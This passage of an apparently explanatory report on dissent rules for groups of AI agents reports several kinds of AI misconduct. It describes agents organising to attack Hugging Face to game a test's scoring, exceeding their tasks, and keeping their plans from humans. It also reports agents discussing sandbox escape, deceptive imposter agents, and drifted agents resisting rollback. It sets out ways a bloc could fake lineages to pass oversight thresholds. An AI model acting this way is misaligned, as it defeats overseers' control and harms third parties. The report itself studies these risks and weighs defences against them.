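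The runs in this experiment were probably more alike than deployed copies would be, because they had the same prompt and no memories, and gave one-word answers with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When Li and Hai let five models reason first on the fact-checking task, the correlation between runs of the same model fell from 1.00 to 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.98). In the ten-agent example, a correlation of 0.80 would still trigger the five-objection rule on about 8.9% of proposals.

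Giving copies different prompts may do little to make their errors independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 AI judges to check labels for e-commerce products, and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. It concluded that adding a new prompt helped little compared with adding a new family. These correlations look lower than Li and Hai's partly because they are measured directly on the errors. In the ten-agent example, latent correlations of 0.84 and 0.60 would produce correlations of about 0.56 and 0.32 between votes.

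The two studies disagree about whether family matters. After adjusting for how capable the models were, Li and Hai found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), like *SynthAVE*, found that relatedness matters. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, gave the same wrong answer more often. Part of the disagreement may come from how broad the word "family" is. Li and Hai's Qwen2.5 family includes models with half a billion to 32 billion parameters, and models of such different sizes cannot have the same weights. Models in a lineage, meaning those descended from one checkpoint, are more closely related. For example, *Correlated Errors* reports that two Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, and one of them appears to be the other with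 image processing added.

It also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Vendors' names may therefore be an unreliable way to tell agents apart.

Even unrelated models can make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 language questions. All nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Kohli estimated that the panel carried about as much information as two independent voters. Copying makes a false bloc much more likely,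 but a group without copies could also produce one.

### Predicting how people voted

All of those tasks have right answers that can be checked. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) comes closer to testing political judgement, which is nearer to what people usually mean by dissent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B received the profiles of 10,912 Americans who had taken part in election surveys in 2012, 2016 and 2020, and had to say which presidential candidate each person had voted for. Each profile stated the person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Each model judged every profile five times at temperature 0.7.

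Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of the people, depending on the election. Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Both models were right about 85% of the time for the 2020 election, so when Claude was wrong about someone, it was nearly always wrong in all five runs. Its mistakes also leaned in consistent directions. In each of the three elections, Claude underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8 to 11 percentage points. Qi and colleagues found that a majority vote over five runs was no fairer to racial groups than a single run.

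They also tried telling the models not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. For Native Americans in 2020, this instruction increased Claude's overestimate of the Democratic share from 12.4 points to 25.8, though that estimate rests on only 89 people. The result still shows how a well-meant instruction can become part of the common factor, because an operator who adds it to every agent's prompt pushes all of them the same way.

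The models in this study predicted other people's votes and had no stake in the answer. Their near-perfect consistency may not carry over to an agent that objects to its own retraining.

### Traits that pass between related models

Agents can share a fault because they come from the same checkpoint or have all read the same thing. Related models can also acquire a fault from each other through training, even when the training data contains no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025.

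In the standard experiment, researchers prompt a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers. Then they take a "student" that starts from the same base model and train it on the remaining output. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl, although it has never seen the teacher's prompt.

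A trait passes from teacher to student much more easily when both share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on small models whose training history they could control. They counted a transfer when a student favoured the teacher's favourite animal more than every student in a comparison group did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs showed transfer, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The gap was narrower for OLMo models, where the median gain was 9.6 points for identical models and 2.5 for those that differed in both starting weights and training data. Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector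 Distillation* (2026) suggests that a shared base helps so much because the traces a trait leaves in the numbers the teacher generates depend partly on features peculiar to one model.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common, low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully retrained student. But they also found that full retraining could transfer the preference when the student had far more data, and Tang and colleagues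 saw transfer under full retraining in a small Pythia model. LoRA clearly makes transfer easier, but it does not seem essential.

The risk arises when an operator trains a group of agents on records of their own work. Suppose one agent has drifted, and the operator removes every record in which it objects to a rollback, then trains the whole lineage on the rest. The remaining records might still pass on some of the drift. This extrapolates from experiments that mostly concern favourite animals. The effect also requires training, and the experiments give no reason to think that an agent could pick up a trait this way just by reading the records.

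Screening for the original fault might not be enough, either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models can pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own.

To find out whether drift is in the weights or the notes, an operator can start a fresh copy with an empty memory and the agent's usual prompt, then show it the disputed proposal. If the copy also objects, the cause is probably in the weights. If it approves, the cause is probably in the notes. The prompt should stay the same because a trait in the weights may appear only under certain prompts. Nief and colleagues trained a student model to favour wolves while its prompt identified it as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 1% when the prompt identified it as Qwen. An operator who tested the fresh copy under a different prompt could therefore wrongly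 blame the memory, restore an old backup and leave the fault in every copy.

### When the copies are right

A common factor can produce a correct objection as easily as a mistaken one. If the weights make one copy good at spotting a rollback that would delete useful work, all the copies will be good at it, and the whole bloc will object for a sound reason. Because the objections are correlated, a reviewer learns less from how many there are, but the objection is no less likely to be right.

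Suppose 5% of proposals are flawed, and an agent objects to 80% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. When one agent objects, the chance that the proposal is flawed rises from 5% to about 30%. If ten independent agents all object, the proposal is almost certainly flawed. If ten copies that always vote together all object, the chance is still about 30%. A reviewer who counted these as ten separate warnings would be far too confident that the proposal was flawed, but one who dismissed them because they came from copies would be ignoring a correct warning about three times in ten.

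## How agents coordinate and recruit others

Copies can form a bloc without communicating. Agents that do communicate can also form one, and it may include agents that would never have objected on their own. They might agree by message on what to do, or see how others have voted and follow them, or a few deviant agents might persuade sound ones to change position. In the memory example, a drifted agent could post a request for objections to the rollback, or make a false but convincing case that the backup is corrupt. Other agents could see eight names on the list of objectors and add their own.

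### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of agents organising themselves by message took place inside OpenAI in July 2026. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined it over six days at the company (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified. One of these agents found a place where it could leave notes for the others, and it used its first message to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Over five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most seem to have hoped to learn how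 the test was scored so they could get a passing mark for an impossible task.

The agents soon divided up the work. One with an unusually large computing budget issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents near the end of their budgets and urged them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results. One recruit promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent replied that the recruit's own score was already lost, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that the recruit should keep its promise. The recruit apparently went ahead. Someone recruiting for a false minority would be asking for much less, because agents can usually object without hurting their own results.

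Of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Many acknowledged in their reasoning logs that the attack was outside their task, and one agent justified continuing by saying that its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that declined to take part at all. They had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing several motives for each. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the scoring system, 25 were following an assignment, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Direct recruitment therefore seems to explain only part of the bloc's growth, since most of the agents joined a project that served a goal they already had.

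The 90% figure excludes the agents that never used the board, who were the great majority of those OpenAI had started. About 95% of the agents involved ran the same unreleased model, so many might have made the same choice after reading the same messages, regardless of how many others took part. The timing suggests that contact mattered, since participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough. But that report brought both new information and social pressure, and the incident doesn't show how much each contributed.

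Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the transcripts, and the same model powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The researchers warn that the agents reading the transcripts made errors, often adopted the perspective of the agent they were studying, and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

The agents in this test cooperated without being asked to, but their training may have encouraged it. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents had been leaving each other notes on unintended message boards since May, and the main model was trained while one of these boards existed. OpenAI also says that a fraction of its training tasks deliberately let models delegate work to other agents and communicate with them. Models trained differently might be slower to organise.

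### Vetoes without a rule

No rule protected dissent in the group, and the agents had only their own convention of allowing vetoes. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the others to consent or veto. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. Another agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none arrived. In both cases, the proposer decided how much weight to give an objection, and no operator enforced the outcome.

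The agents also kept their disagreements among themselves. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. Some said they had no way to do it, or that reporting was not their task. A dissent protection would give them a way to report, but the operator might also have to tell them when to use it.

### The wiki posts

On 4 September 2026, four independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which describes a similar case. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the agents were apparently working on a web research test and used a public wiki to exchange messages about it. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) quotes the collective's finding of about 18,000 posts, in which agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and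 shared answers.

*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 self-given names over six weeks, or about five posts per name. The number of agents is less certain, because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. Fortune gives a somewhat different total of over 15,000 edits in roughly two months.

This evidence is more limited than that from the Hugging Face incident because the researchers had to reconstruct events from the agents' public posts. OpenAI has acknowledged the activity on this German wiki. Volunteers have since reported other sites, according to Axios, but most of those reports remain unconfirmed.

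The wiki case still makes the Hugging Face incident look less like an isolated event. According to Fortune, researchers believe that a separate group of agents was responsible for the wiki case, and these agents had permission to use the web. In both cases, agents from one developer found each other and pooled their work without being told to. Neither case shows whether agents from competing companies would do the same, and neither group was voting under a dissent protection. The wiki agents were also trying to do well on a test, which gave them a reason to cooperate that agents voting on a rollback might lack.

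### Following a visible majority

Agents can influence each other without any such messages if they can see how others have voted. This usually works against a minority. The model by Mansuri and colleagues, which gave the critical rate of withheld dissent earlier, also estimates how quickly a small minority grows or shrinks. If the minority is right, each round of discussion multiplies its size by roughly

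Λ = 1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ

Here *c* is the rate at which agents withhold dissent, and *a* and *γ* are the rates of internalisation and net correction, as before. The minority grows when Λ is above 1.

The same reasoning can be applied to a minority that is wrong. Dissent still prompts agents to reconsider, but reconsidering now tends to take them away from the minority's answer, so the last term changes sign:

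Λ = 1 − c·a − (1 − c)·γ

If *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, which match an illustration in the paper, and agents withhold 30% of their dissent, the multiplier is 1.27 for a correct minority and 0.43 for a mistaken one. Twelve mistaken objectors would shrink to about five after one round and two after the next. Open discussion between ordinary agents would thus eliminate this false minority while helping a correct one to grow. But if agents withhold 80% of their dissent, the multipliers fall to 0.72 and 0.48, and the correct minority also disappears, though more slowly than the mistaken one.

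Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on teams built from nine language models. Each agent held some of the clues to a problem, and the team had to pool them to solve it. The researchers told some teams to answer honestly and others to value cohesion, and gave a third set no instruction. Withholding rose as the pressure to agree increased. The models that reason before answering withheld less than the others. But they internalised answers so readily that they still stayed above their critical rate in all three conditions, which means a correct minority would tend to die out among them.

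In a follow-up with four models, the researchers controlled how often agents withheld their dissent. When agents always withheld it, discussion brought almost no improvement. When agents never withheld it, only GPT-4o-mini's teams gained more from discussion. The other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same answers in private as in public, so they had hardly any hidden dissent to reveal. An invitation to object may therefore come too late if the agents have already seen the majority's answer. A designer could avoid this by collecting objections before showing any agent how the others voted.

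### When conformity helps a bloc

A false minority benefits from conformity if it can pass for a majority. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) cites an attack on AI debates by Cui and Du as evidence that pressure to conform can by itself derail a debate.

The danger depends on which votes each agent can see. Suppose 12 agents in a group of 100 object, and every other agent sees the votes of three agents chosen at random. Objectors will be a majority of those three only about 4% of the time. If 30 agents object, this rises to about 22%. But if the system shows the latest three votes, three objectors who vote in quick succession can make the objection look unanimous to the next agent. Twelve objectors could repeat this several times during one vote.

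### One persuasive agent among four

Persuasion is harder to study because it depends on what the agents argue. Le Mercier and colleagues measured its effects in chess, where a strong engine can score every decision. Four agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro played as a team against an engine set to the level of a strong human player. For each move, they had four candidates of different quality. Each agent analysed one candidate, read all the analyses and recommended a move. The team then voted. The researchers ran 20 games under each set of conditions and scored the final positions in hundredths of a pawn.

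When all four agents were honest, the team's median result was 198 points ahead, or about two pawns. In other games, an agent with secret instructions misrepresented the quality of a move, argued for a weak one and voted for it. The median result fell to 116 points behind. With instructions that the researchers had refined over many rounds to do more damage and evade detection, it fell to 284.5 points behind.

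The deceptive agent hurt the team through its arguments rather than by taking away one good vote. When the researchers replaced an agent with a weak but honest player, the team still finished 91 points ahead, and the difference from the normal team was not statistically significant. A deceptive agent had only one vote in four, so it needed to win support from others. The group adopted the refined imposter's move on 20% of the turns when a separate detector had not flagged it.

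The imposter also made agents that were right more likely to side with a majority that disagreed with them. Le Mercier and colleagues counted an agent as a dissenter if it recommended a different move from the majority before the vote. Among dissenters that had recommended the best move, 30.8% voted with the majority in ordinary games, compared with 65.0% in games with the refined imposter.

A drifted agent would probably be less persuasive than this imposter, because nobody would have tuned its arguments through repeated trials. But persuasion could be easier outside chess. Most proposals have no engine to score them, and an agent may have no quick way to check a false claim about a backup.

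### How often dissenters give way

In some games, the agents received extra text just before voting that gave the detector's estimate of the probability that each teammate was an imposter. When no imposter was present, this text made dissenters much more likely to join the majority, even though the estimates were almost always zero and should have made little difference.

| Type of game | Dissenters who gave way, without the text | With the text | Dissenters with the best move who gave way, without the text | With the text |
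|---|---|---|---|---|
| No imposter | 36.9% | 77.1% | 30.8% | 84.6% |
| No imposter, but agents warned of one | 35.4% | 71.7% | 38.2% | 54.1% |
| Refined imposter | 50.0% | 70.2% | 65.0% | 62.1% |
| Refined imposter, and agents warned | 36.0% | 64.1% | 24.2% | 73.3% |

A simple average over the four types of game gives about 40% without the text and 71% with it. Le Mercier and colleagues found that agents understood the text in several incompatible ways. In 29% of cases, an agent took the low probabilities as evidence that its teammates were competent, and so gave their opinions more weight. Other agents concluded that if nobody else was an imposter, they must be the imposter.

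The exact percentages warrant some caution because the experiment used only one model and one task. Some may also rest on few cases. For example, 30.8% and 84.6% match 4 out of 13 and 11 out of 13. Still, the text raised the overall rate in every type of game.

Under a rule that counts objections, pressure of this size could keep most honest minorities from reaching the trigger threshold, even one that seems low. Suppose the threshold is ten and dissenters give way at the rates in the first row of the table. Without the text, 16 agents would need to disagree at the start for about ten to remain at the vote, compared with 44 when the text is present.

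### Whether an organised bloc would hold out

None of these experiments compared an organised bloc with an honest agent dissenting alone, so any answer has to be inferred. Agents under someone's control have the clearest advantage. The imposter in the chess games was instructed to vote for its chosen move, whatever the others argued. Ten agents with similar instructions would supply ten objections at the vote, while honest dissent would have to start with 16 or 44 agents to supply as many.

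Social pressure would then also raise the share of controlled agents among the remaining objectors. Suppose 12 honest and 12 controlled agents object at first, and only honest ones give way. If 37% of the honest agents do, controlled agents make up about 61% of the remaining objectors. If 77% do, the share is about 81%. A system that pushes its agents towards agreement may therefore protect mostly controlled dissenters.

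Controlled agents could also attract a few others. In the model by Mansuri and colleagues, a mistaken minority shrinks because its members change their minds. If 12 of 100 agents never change their minds, those 12 remain in the minority. With the same illustrative values, they would also win over about two of the other 88 each round, though most of these recruits would soon change back.

Copies that nobody controls might also have an advantage because they tend to act together. Suppose 12 agents object, the threshold is ten objections, and each agent has a 37% chance of giving way. If they decide independently, at least ten will hold out only about 12% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same choice, all 12 will hold out about 63% of the time. When the chance of giving way is 77%, independent dissenters almost never keep ten objections, while the copies still do so 23% of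 the time. Each copy in this example is as likely to give way as an independent agent, but correlation helps because the bloc needs nearly all its members to hold out at once.

Agents that joined through persuasion are probably less reliable, because whatever made them easy to recruit may also make them easy to win back. The Hugging Face incident showed some of the weaknesses of a bloc that depends on messages. Agents ignored requests to hold off and overwrote each other's work. The agent that first proposed one of the self-sacrificing experiments set it up, then removed it minutes before finishing because it concluded that the risk to its own result was too high. On 12 July, many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The agents' failure to find anything useful about the scoring system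 probably also contributed to the drop.

An operator might use this difference by presenting the case against an objection and asking the objectors to vote again. Recruits who had believed a false claim might withdraw, but so might honest dissenters who were right, while agents instructed to object would keep objecting. Persistence is therefore poor evidence that an objector is sincere, even though it was one of the features that led the classifier in Minority Sentinel to mistake wrong minorities for sound ones.

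## Weighting identities so that copies add little

Most of the rules described so far are easy to flood because they give every identity one vote. A designer could instead give related identities a smaller combined weight, so that a ninth copy of an objector adds almost nothing. The system would then need a reliable way to tell which identities are related. Douceur's "The Sybil Attack" (2002) explains why that is hard.

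### Identities without a certifier

Douceur considered how a computer can decide whether two unfamiliar identities on a network belong to different parties. It can ask a trusted authority, test the identities itself, or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for them. Without an authority, it has to rely on testing or vouching, and an attacker can exploit both.

A test might set each identity a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest legitimate member to solve in time, so an attacker with 50 times that member's resources can pass as 50 members. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to pass under one name after another, without limit.

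Vouching fails once an attacker has enough identities in the group. If the group admits anyone whom five members vouch for, an attacker with five identities in it can use them to vouch for any number of others. An attacker who can sustain only one identity at a time can still get many admitted if members test newcomers at different times. In a group with 100 honest members, the attacker can present a different name to each of 20 sets of five and gain 20 identities.

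Douceur concluded that a group without an authority is safe only if its members have nearly equal resources, everyone validates all identities at the same time, and each identity needs more members to vouch for it than there are faulty members in the whole system. He thought these conditions unrealistic for any large network. They seem no more realistic for AI agents, since one group might include a hobbyist's single agent and a company with its own data centre. A puzzle also doesn't stop copies that each have their own computing power.

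The remaining option is certification. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the published papers on the problem either recommended certification or offered no solution. The survey also notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each participant receives only one certificate.

Some systems depend implicitly on a certifier. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates addresses. A change in how addresses work could have removed the protection even if the storage network stayed the same. Similarly, a group that admits one agent per cloud account relies on the cloud company's sign-up checks.

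Even with a perfect certifier, the designer has to choose whether to count running agents, owners, sets of weights or sources of information. Eleven copies count as 11 running agents, but they may count as one under each of the other measures.

### Four units of counting

| Unit | What someone has to verify | How a bloc can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who answers for each agent | Nominees and shell companies, or a fault in a model that many principals use |
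| Lineage | Which weights each agent runs and what they descend from | Disguised weights, or recruits from other lineages |
| Source of evidence | What each agent read before it objected | Hidden or invented sources |
| Stake or reputation | Each agent's deposit or past record | Money, or months of good behaviour |

*AgentCity* proposes a way to trace agents to their owners, called principals. Every agent, tool and sub-agent inherits the principal of whatever created it, and a public blockchain stores the link. If an agent launched nine copies of itself, all ten would trace back to the same person, and any fines or other sanctions would fall on that person.

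The voting rules don't use this information. Each agent has one vote, whatever its stake or reputation, and 20% of agents can petition for a new legislative session. In the planned simulation of 200 agents, an owner who paid the deposits for 40 of them could call a session alone. A designer could prevent this by counting the principals behind a petition rather than the agents.

Counting principals would still not stop someone from recruiting other people to register agents, as happened with the 443 real shareholders in Dee Valley. Counting principals also treats ten companies as ten voices even if they all deploy the same faulty model. *AgentCity* recognises that a compromised model provider could corrupt many owners' agents at once, and proposes using several providers to limit the damage.

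Counting lineages deals with the shared model directly, but current identity schemes mostly don't establish an agent's lineage. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the standards for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. ERC-8004 sets up registries for agents' identities, reputations and validation results. ERC-8126 lets agents register themselves and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. ERC-7857 represents an agent as a token and can encrypt its model parameters. Only two of the 13 standards written specifically for AI agents were final at the time, although developers already use some of the drafts.

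In Xia and colleagues' formal model, an agent has an identifier, cryptographic keys, a list of capabilities, a level of autonomy and a reference to its underlying model, "which may be opaque". A registry can therefore confirm that the same key signed two objections, but this doesn't reveal whether two different keys belong to copies. Current proof systems also can't verify a language model with 13 billion parameters, according to the survey. Secure hardware could instead sign a statement of which model it is running, but everyone would have to trust the hardware's maker as another certifier.

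An operator that holds the models' weights can test whether one model was derived from another. The quickest test compares a short digital fingerprint of each weight file. It identifies exact copies, but an attacker can defeat it by changing a single number. Comparing the weights themselves is harder to defeat, because light retraining leaves most of a model's weights close to its parent's, while models trained from separate random starts lack this resemblance.

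An outsider who can only question the agents has to look for shared mistakes. These are weaker evidence, because two models can give the same wrong answers without any known connection, as the Google and Writer models did. An attacker who learned the test questions could also train a copy to answer them differently. To weight votes, it may be enough to group agents by how often they make the same mistakes, without establishing their ancestry.

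**Sources of evidence.** In the memory example, all 100 agents read the same notes. If 12 of them object because of one false note, their objections have a single source, even if the 12 agents run on unrelated models. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information about the question beyond the earlier reports. The agent that wrote it may still be honest and separate from the others.

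To count sources, the system needs a record of what each agent read. Bara proves that it is impossible in general to tell from the reports alone whether they share an origin. Agents and their principals may falsify that record if separate sources give them more influence. Even a record kept honestly will miss links that nobody knows about, such as two datasets with different names that describe the same people. An agent's model weights are also a source, because an agent asked to summarise a document may add or correct something from its training.

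**Stake and reputation.** Weighting agents by stake or reputation avoids having to work out which agents are related. If an agent's weight is proportional to the money it puts at risk, splitting the money among ten copies gains nothing, but the richest principal has the most influence. A flat deposit for each agent, by contrast, only sets a price for each additional vote. NEAR, a blockchain platform, warns developers that fees and token weighting make a Sybil attack more expensive but do not establish that accounts belong to different people.

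Reputation makes an attacker wait. In the protocol that Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, designed for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, newcomers have a fixed minimum weight and cannot review or dispute anything. Each agent's local reputation is

r = α / (α + β)

where α and β both start at 1. Good outcomes raise α and bad ones raise β. Johnson combines this with a measure of how far other trusted agents trust the agent, and sets upper and lower limits on the resulting weight. In a simulation of 100 agents with seven types of behaviour, the full protocol reached 80.7% precision under the harsher conditions, compared with 74.0% for a majority vote. (Precision is the share of accepted items that deserved acceptance.) Reputation weighting accounted for 6.9 points. Making agents commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's helped more, by at least 8.2 points.

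This measure has a serious drawback for protecting dissent, because it counts a vote against the final decision as a bad outcome. Take an agent with eight good outcomes and two bad ones, and so a reputation of 9/12, or 0.75. If it then votes against ten decisions that pass anyway, its reputation falls to 9/22, or 0.41, even if it was right every time. It might also lose the right to file disputes, which Johnson reserves for agents with high reputations. Meanwhile, copies that vote with the majority for months would each build up a separate reputation and gain weight. Johnson notes that agents running the same model make correlated judgements, but the protocol doesn't require reviewers to run different ones.

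### The effective number

Grouping agents by lineage or source does not determine how much weight a group of 11 should get. Counting it as 11 rewards copying, while counting it as one ignores anything its members found out separately. The effective number gives a value in between.

Suppose *m* agents each estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has an error with variance *v*, and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. Adding up the errors gives a total variance of mv + m(m − 1)ρv, where the first term comes from the individual errors and the second from every pairing of one agent with another. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

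v[1 + ρ(m − 1)] / m

The average of *k* independent estimates would have a variance of v/k. The two averages are equally accurate when

k = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

This *k* is the effective number of agents. It equals *m* when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. In between, it rises with each additional agent but never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of copies counts as at most two independent agents, and with a correlation of 0.8, at most 1.25.

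Bara derives the same formula from a model of agents reading one document. Each report's error comes partly from the document, which may be wrong, and partly from the agent's misreading. If agents misread independently, ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from the document. Adding readers averages out the misreadings but not the document's error. Agents that run the same model also tend to misread in the same way, which raises ρ and lowers the ceiling.

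The formula is exact when errors follow a normal distribution and every pair has the same correlation. Objections are yes-or-no votes, so for them the formula is an approximation.

### Thirty-two reports from one memo

Bara tested the idea with a small language model from Anthropic's Haiku class, which read short memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies. Each memo gave one division's revenue directly, a second's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total. The memos were somewhat inaccurate, so even a perfect reader would typically have missed a company's true revenue by 50. The average company earned 500.

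For 300 companies, Bara combined between one and 32 reports on a single memo and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The naive method treated the reports as independent. With one report, its range contained the true figure 94.0% of the time. With 32, it did so only 26.3% of the time, because adding reports narrowed the range but hardly improved the estimate. When the method took the shared memo into account, the range contained the true figure between 85.0% and 94.0% of the time.

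In a second test, the number of reports stayed at 16 while the number of separate memos rose from one to 16. With one memo, the naive range was right 40.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the method that tracked sources. When each report had its own memo, both were right 92.7% of the time, so the number of reports did no harm by itself.

The remaining error in the source-tracking method came largely from the shared model. Errors in repeated readings of the same memo had a correlation of 0.719. When Bara also corrected for this correlation, the range was right between 94.0% and 95.3% of the time. He chose this correction after seeing the simpler method fail, but he estimated the correlation from separate data.

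Bara's estimates imply a total correlation of about 0.81 between reports on the same memo. By the formula, 32 such reports are worth about 1.2 independent ones. This result comes from one small model and one kind of artificial arithmetic problem, in which the agents were estimating a number rather than deciding whether to object.

### The 100 agents, reweighted

In the memory example, two drifted agents and nine copies of them would make up 10.1% of the group on a plain count, just enough to pause the rollback. Now suppose the system gives each lineage a weight equal to its effective number and splits that weight equally among its members. The two drifted agents and their copies form one lineage, and the other 98 agents form 14 lineages of seven. Assume a correlation of 0.8 within each lineage and none between lineages.

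- The bloc counts as 11 / (1 + 0.8 × 10), or 1.22.
- Each of the other lineages counts as 7 / (1 + 0.8 × 6), or 1.21, which makes 16.9 for all 14.
- The bloc's share is 1.22 / (1.22 + 16.9), or 6.7%.

The two drifted agents already had 6.2% of the total weight before anyone copied them, so the nine copies added only half a percentage point. Further copies could never trigger the pause, because the bloc's weight cannot exceed 1.25, or 6.9% of the total. Two whole lineages that object together have about 13%, which is enough to trigger it.

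The result does not depend much on the assumed correlation of 0.8. Li and Hai's average for runs of one model implies a correlation between votes of roughly 0.56. At that value, the bloc has 6.9% of the weight and can never exceed 7.4%. Copying becomes effective again only if the correlation within lineages is about 0.2 or less, and at 0.2 an attacker would need 390 copies.

The assumption that lineages are independent is less safe. Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to only about two independent voters. If agents in different lineages had a correlation of 0.3, the other 98 agents would be equivalent to about three independent voters, not 16.9. The lineage totals can still serve as voting weights, but a reviewer shouldn't treat them as a measure of how much evidence the group has.

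### New ways to reach 10%

Under weighting, an attacker gains little from adding ordinary copies but a lot from faking a new lineage. The whole group now has a weight of about 18, so 10% is only 1.8. If the attacker passes off one copy as the only member of a new lineage, it counts as a full voice. Together with the two drifted agents, it has 11.1% of the weight, so the attacker needs only one disguised copy to reach 10%, compared with nine ordinary copies under the plain count.

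The two drifted agents also now need only four recruits instead of eight, because an agent in a small lineage has more weight than one in a large lineage, and the two start with 6.2% instead of 2%.

A higher threshold would help against both tactics, but at 15% two honest lineages of seven could no longer trigger a pause. The scheme is therefore only as strong as the test that decides which agents belong together. A single operator with access to all the model weights can probably run that test well. In an open group where agents declare their own models, the weighted rule could be easier to attack than the unweighted one.

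### Grouping the wrong agents together

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, measured what happens when a market that pays people for training data groups its participants correctly, incompletely or wrongly. A common payment method, the Shapley value, gives each provider its average contribution over all the orders in which providers could have joined. Suppose two providers' data is useful only in combination, so each earns half. If one of them splits its data between two accounts, and all three accounts are now necessary, each account earns a third, so that provider gets two thirds for the same data.

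Their remedy is to group items that appear to be copies, keep one representative of each group, and pay groups instead of accounts. They tested it on an artificial classification task with eight providers. An attacker who spread duplicated data over several accounts earned 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary method, and 0.96 times with grouping. But an attacker who divided the original data among three accounts, with no overlap, still earned 1.61 times the honest payment. Only a version that was given each account's owner removed that gain.

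The equivalent in a group of agents would be one principal running ten agents on ten unrelated models. A lineage test would correctly find ten lineages, and only a record of ownership would show that the agents share a principal.

Wrong groupings could be worse than none. When Burnat and Davidson deliberately merged unrelated items at a rate of 40% and split each group's payment equally among its accounts, the attacker's gain rose to 2.46. An attacker with several accounts in a mixed group takes most of that group's payment from the honest members.

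The lineage weights above have the same flaw, because they divide each lineage's weight equally among its members. Suppose one of the seven agents in a lineage drifts and someone adds 43 copies of it. The drifted agent and its copies then make up 44 of the lineage's 50 members and hold 88% of its weight, while the share held by the six honest agents, which may belong to other companies, drops from 86% to 12%. The system could prevent this by dividing each lineage's weight among principals first and then among each principal's agents, but it would have to verify every agent's lineage and principal.

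Choosing how similar two items must be before the system groups them is also difficult. In Burnat and Davidson's tests on images, the defence worked with a similarity cut-off of 0.90 or higher. On news text it worked at 0.90 or lower, and at 0.95 or higher the attacker's gain returned to about 1.78. A cut-off tuned on one kind of objection may therefore fail on another.

### Weighting without a cut-off

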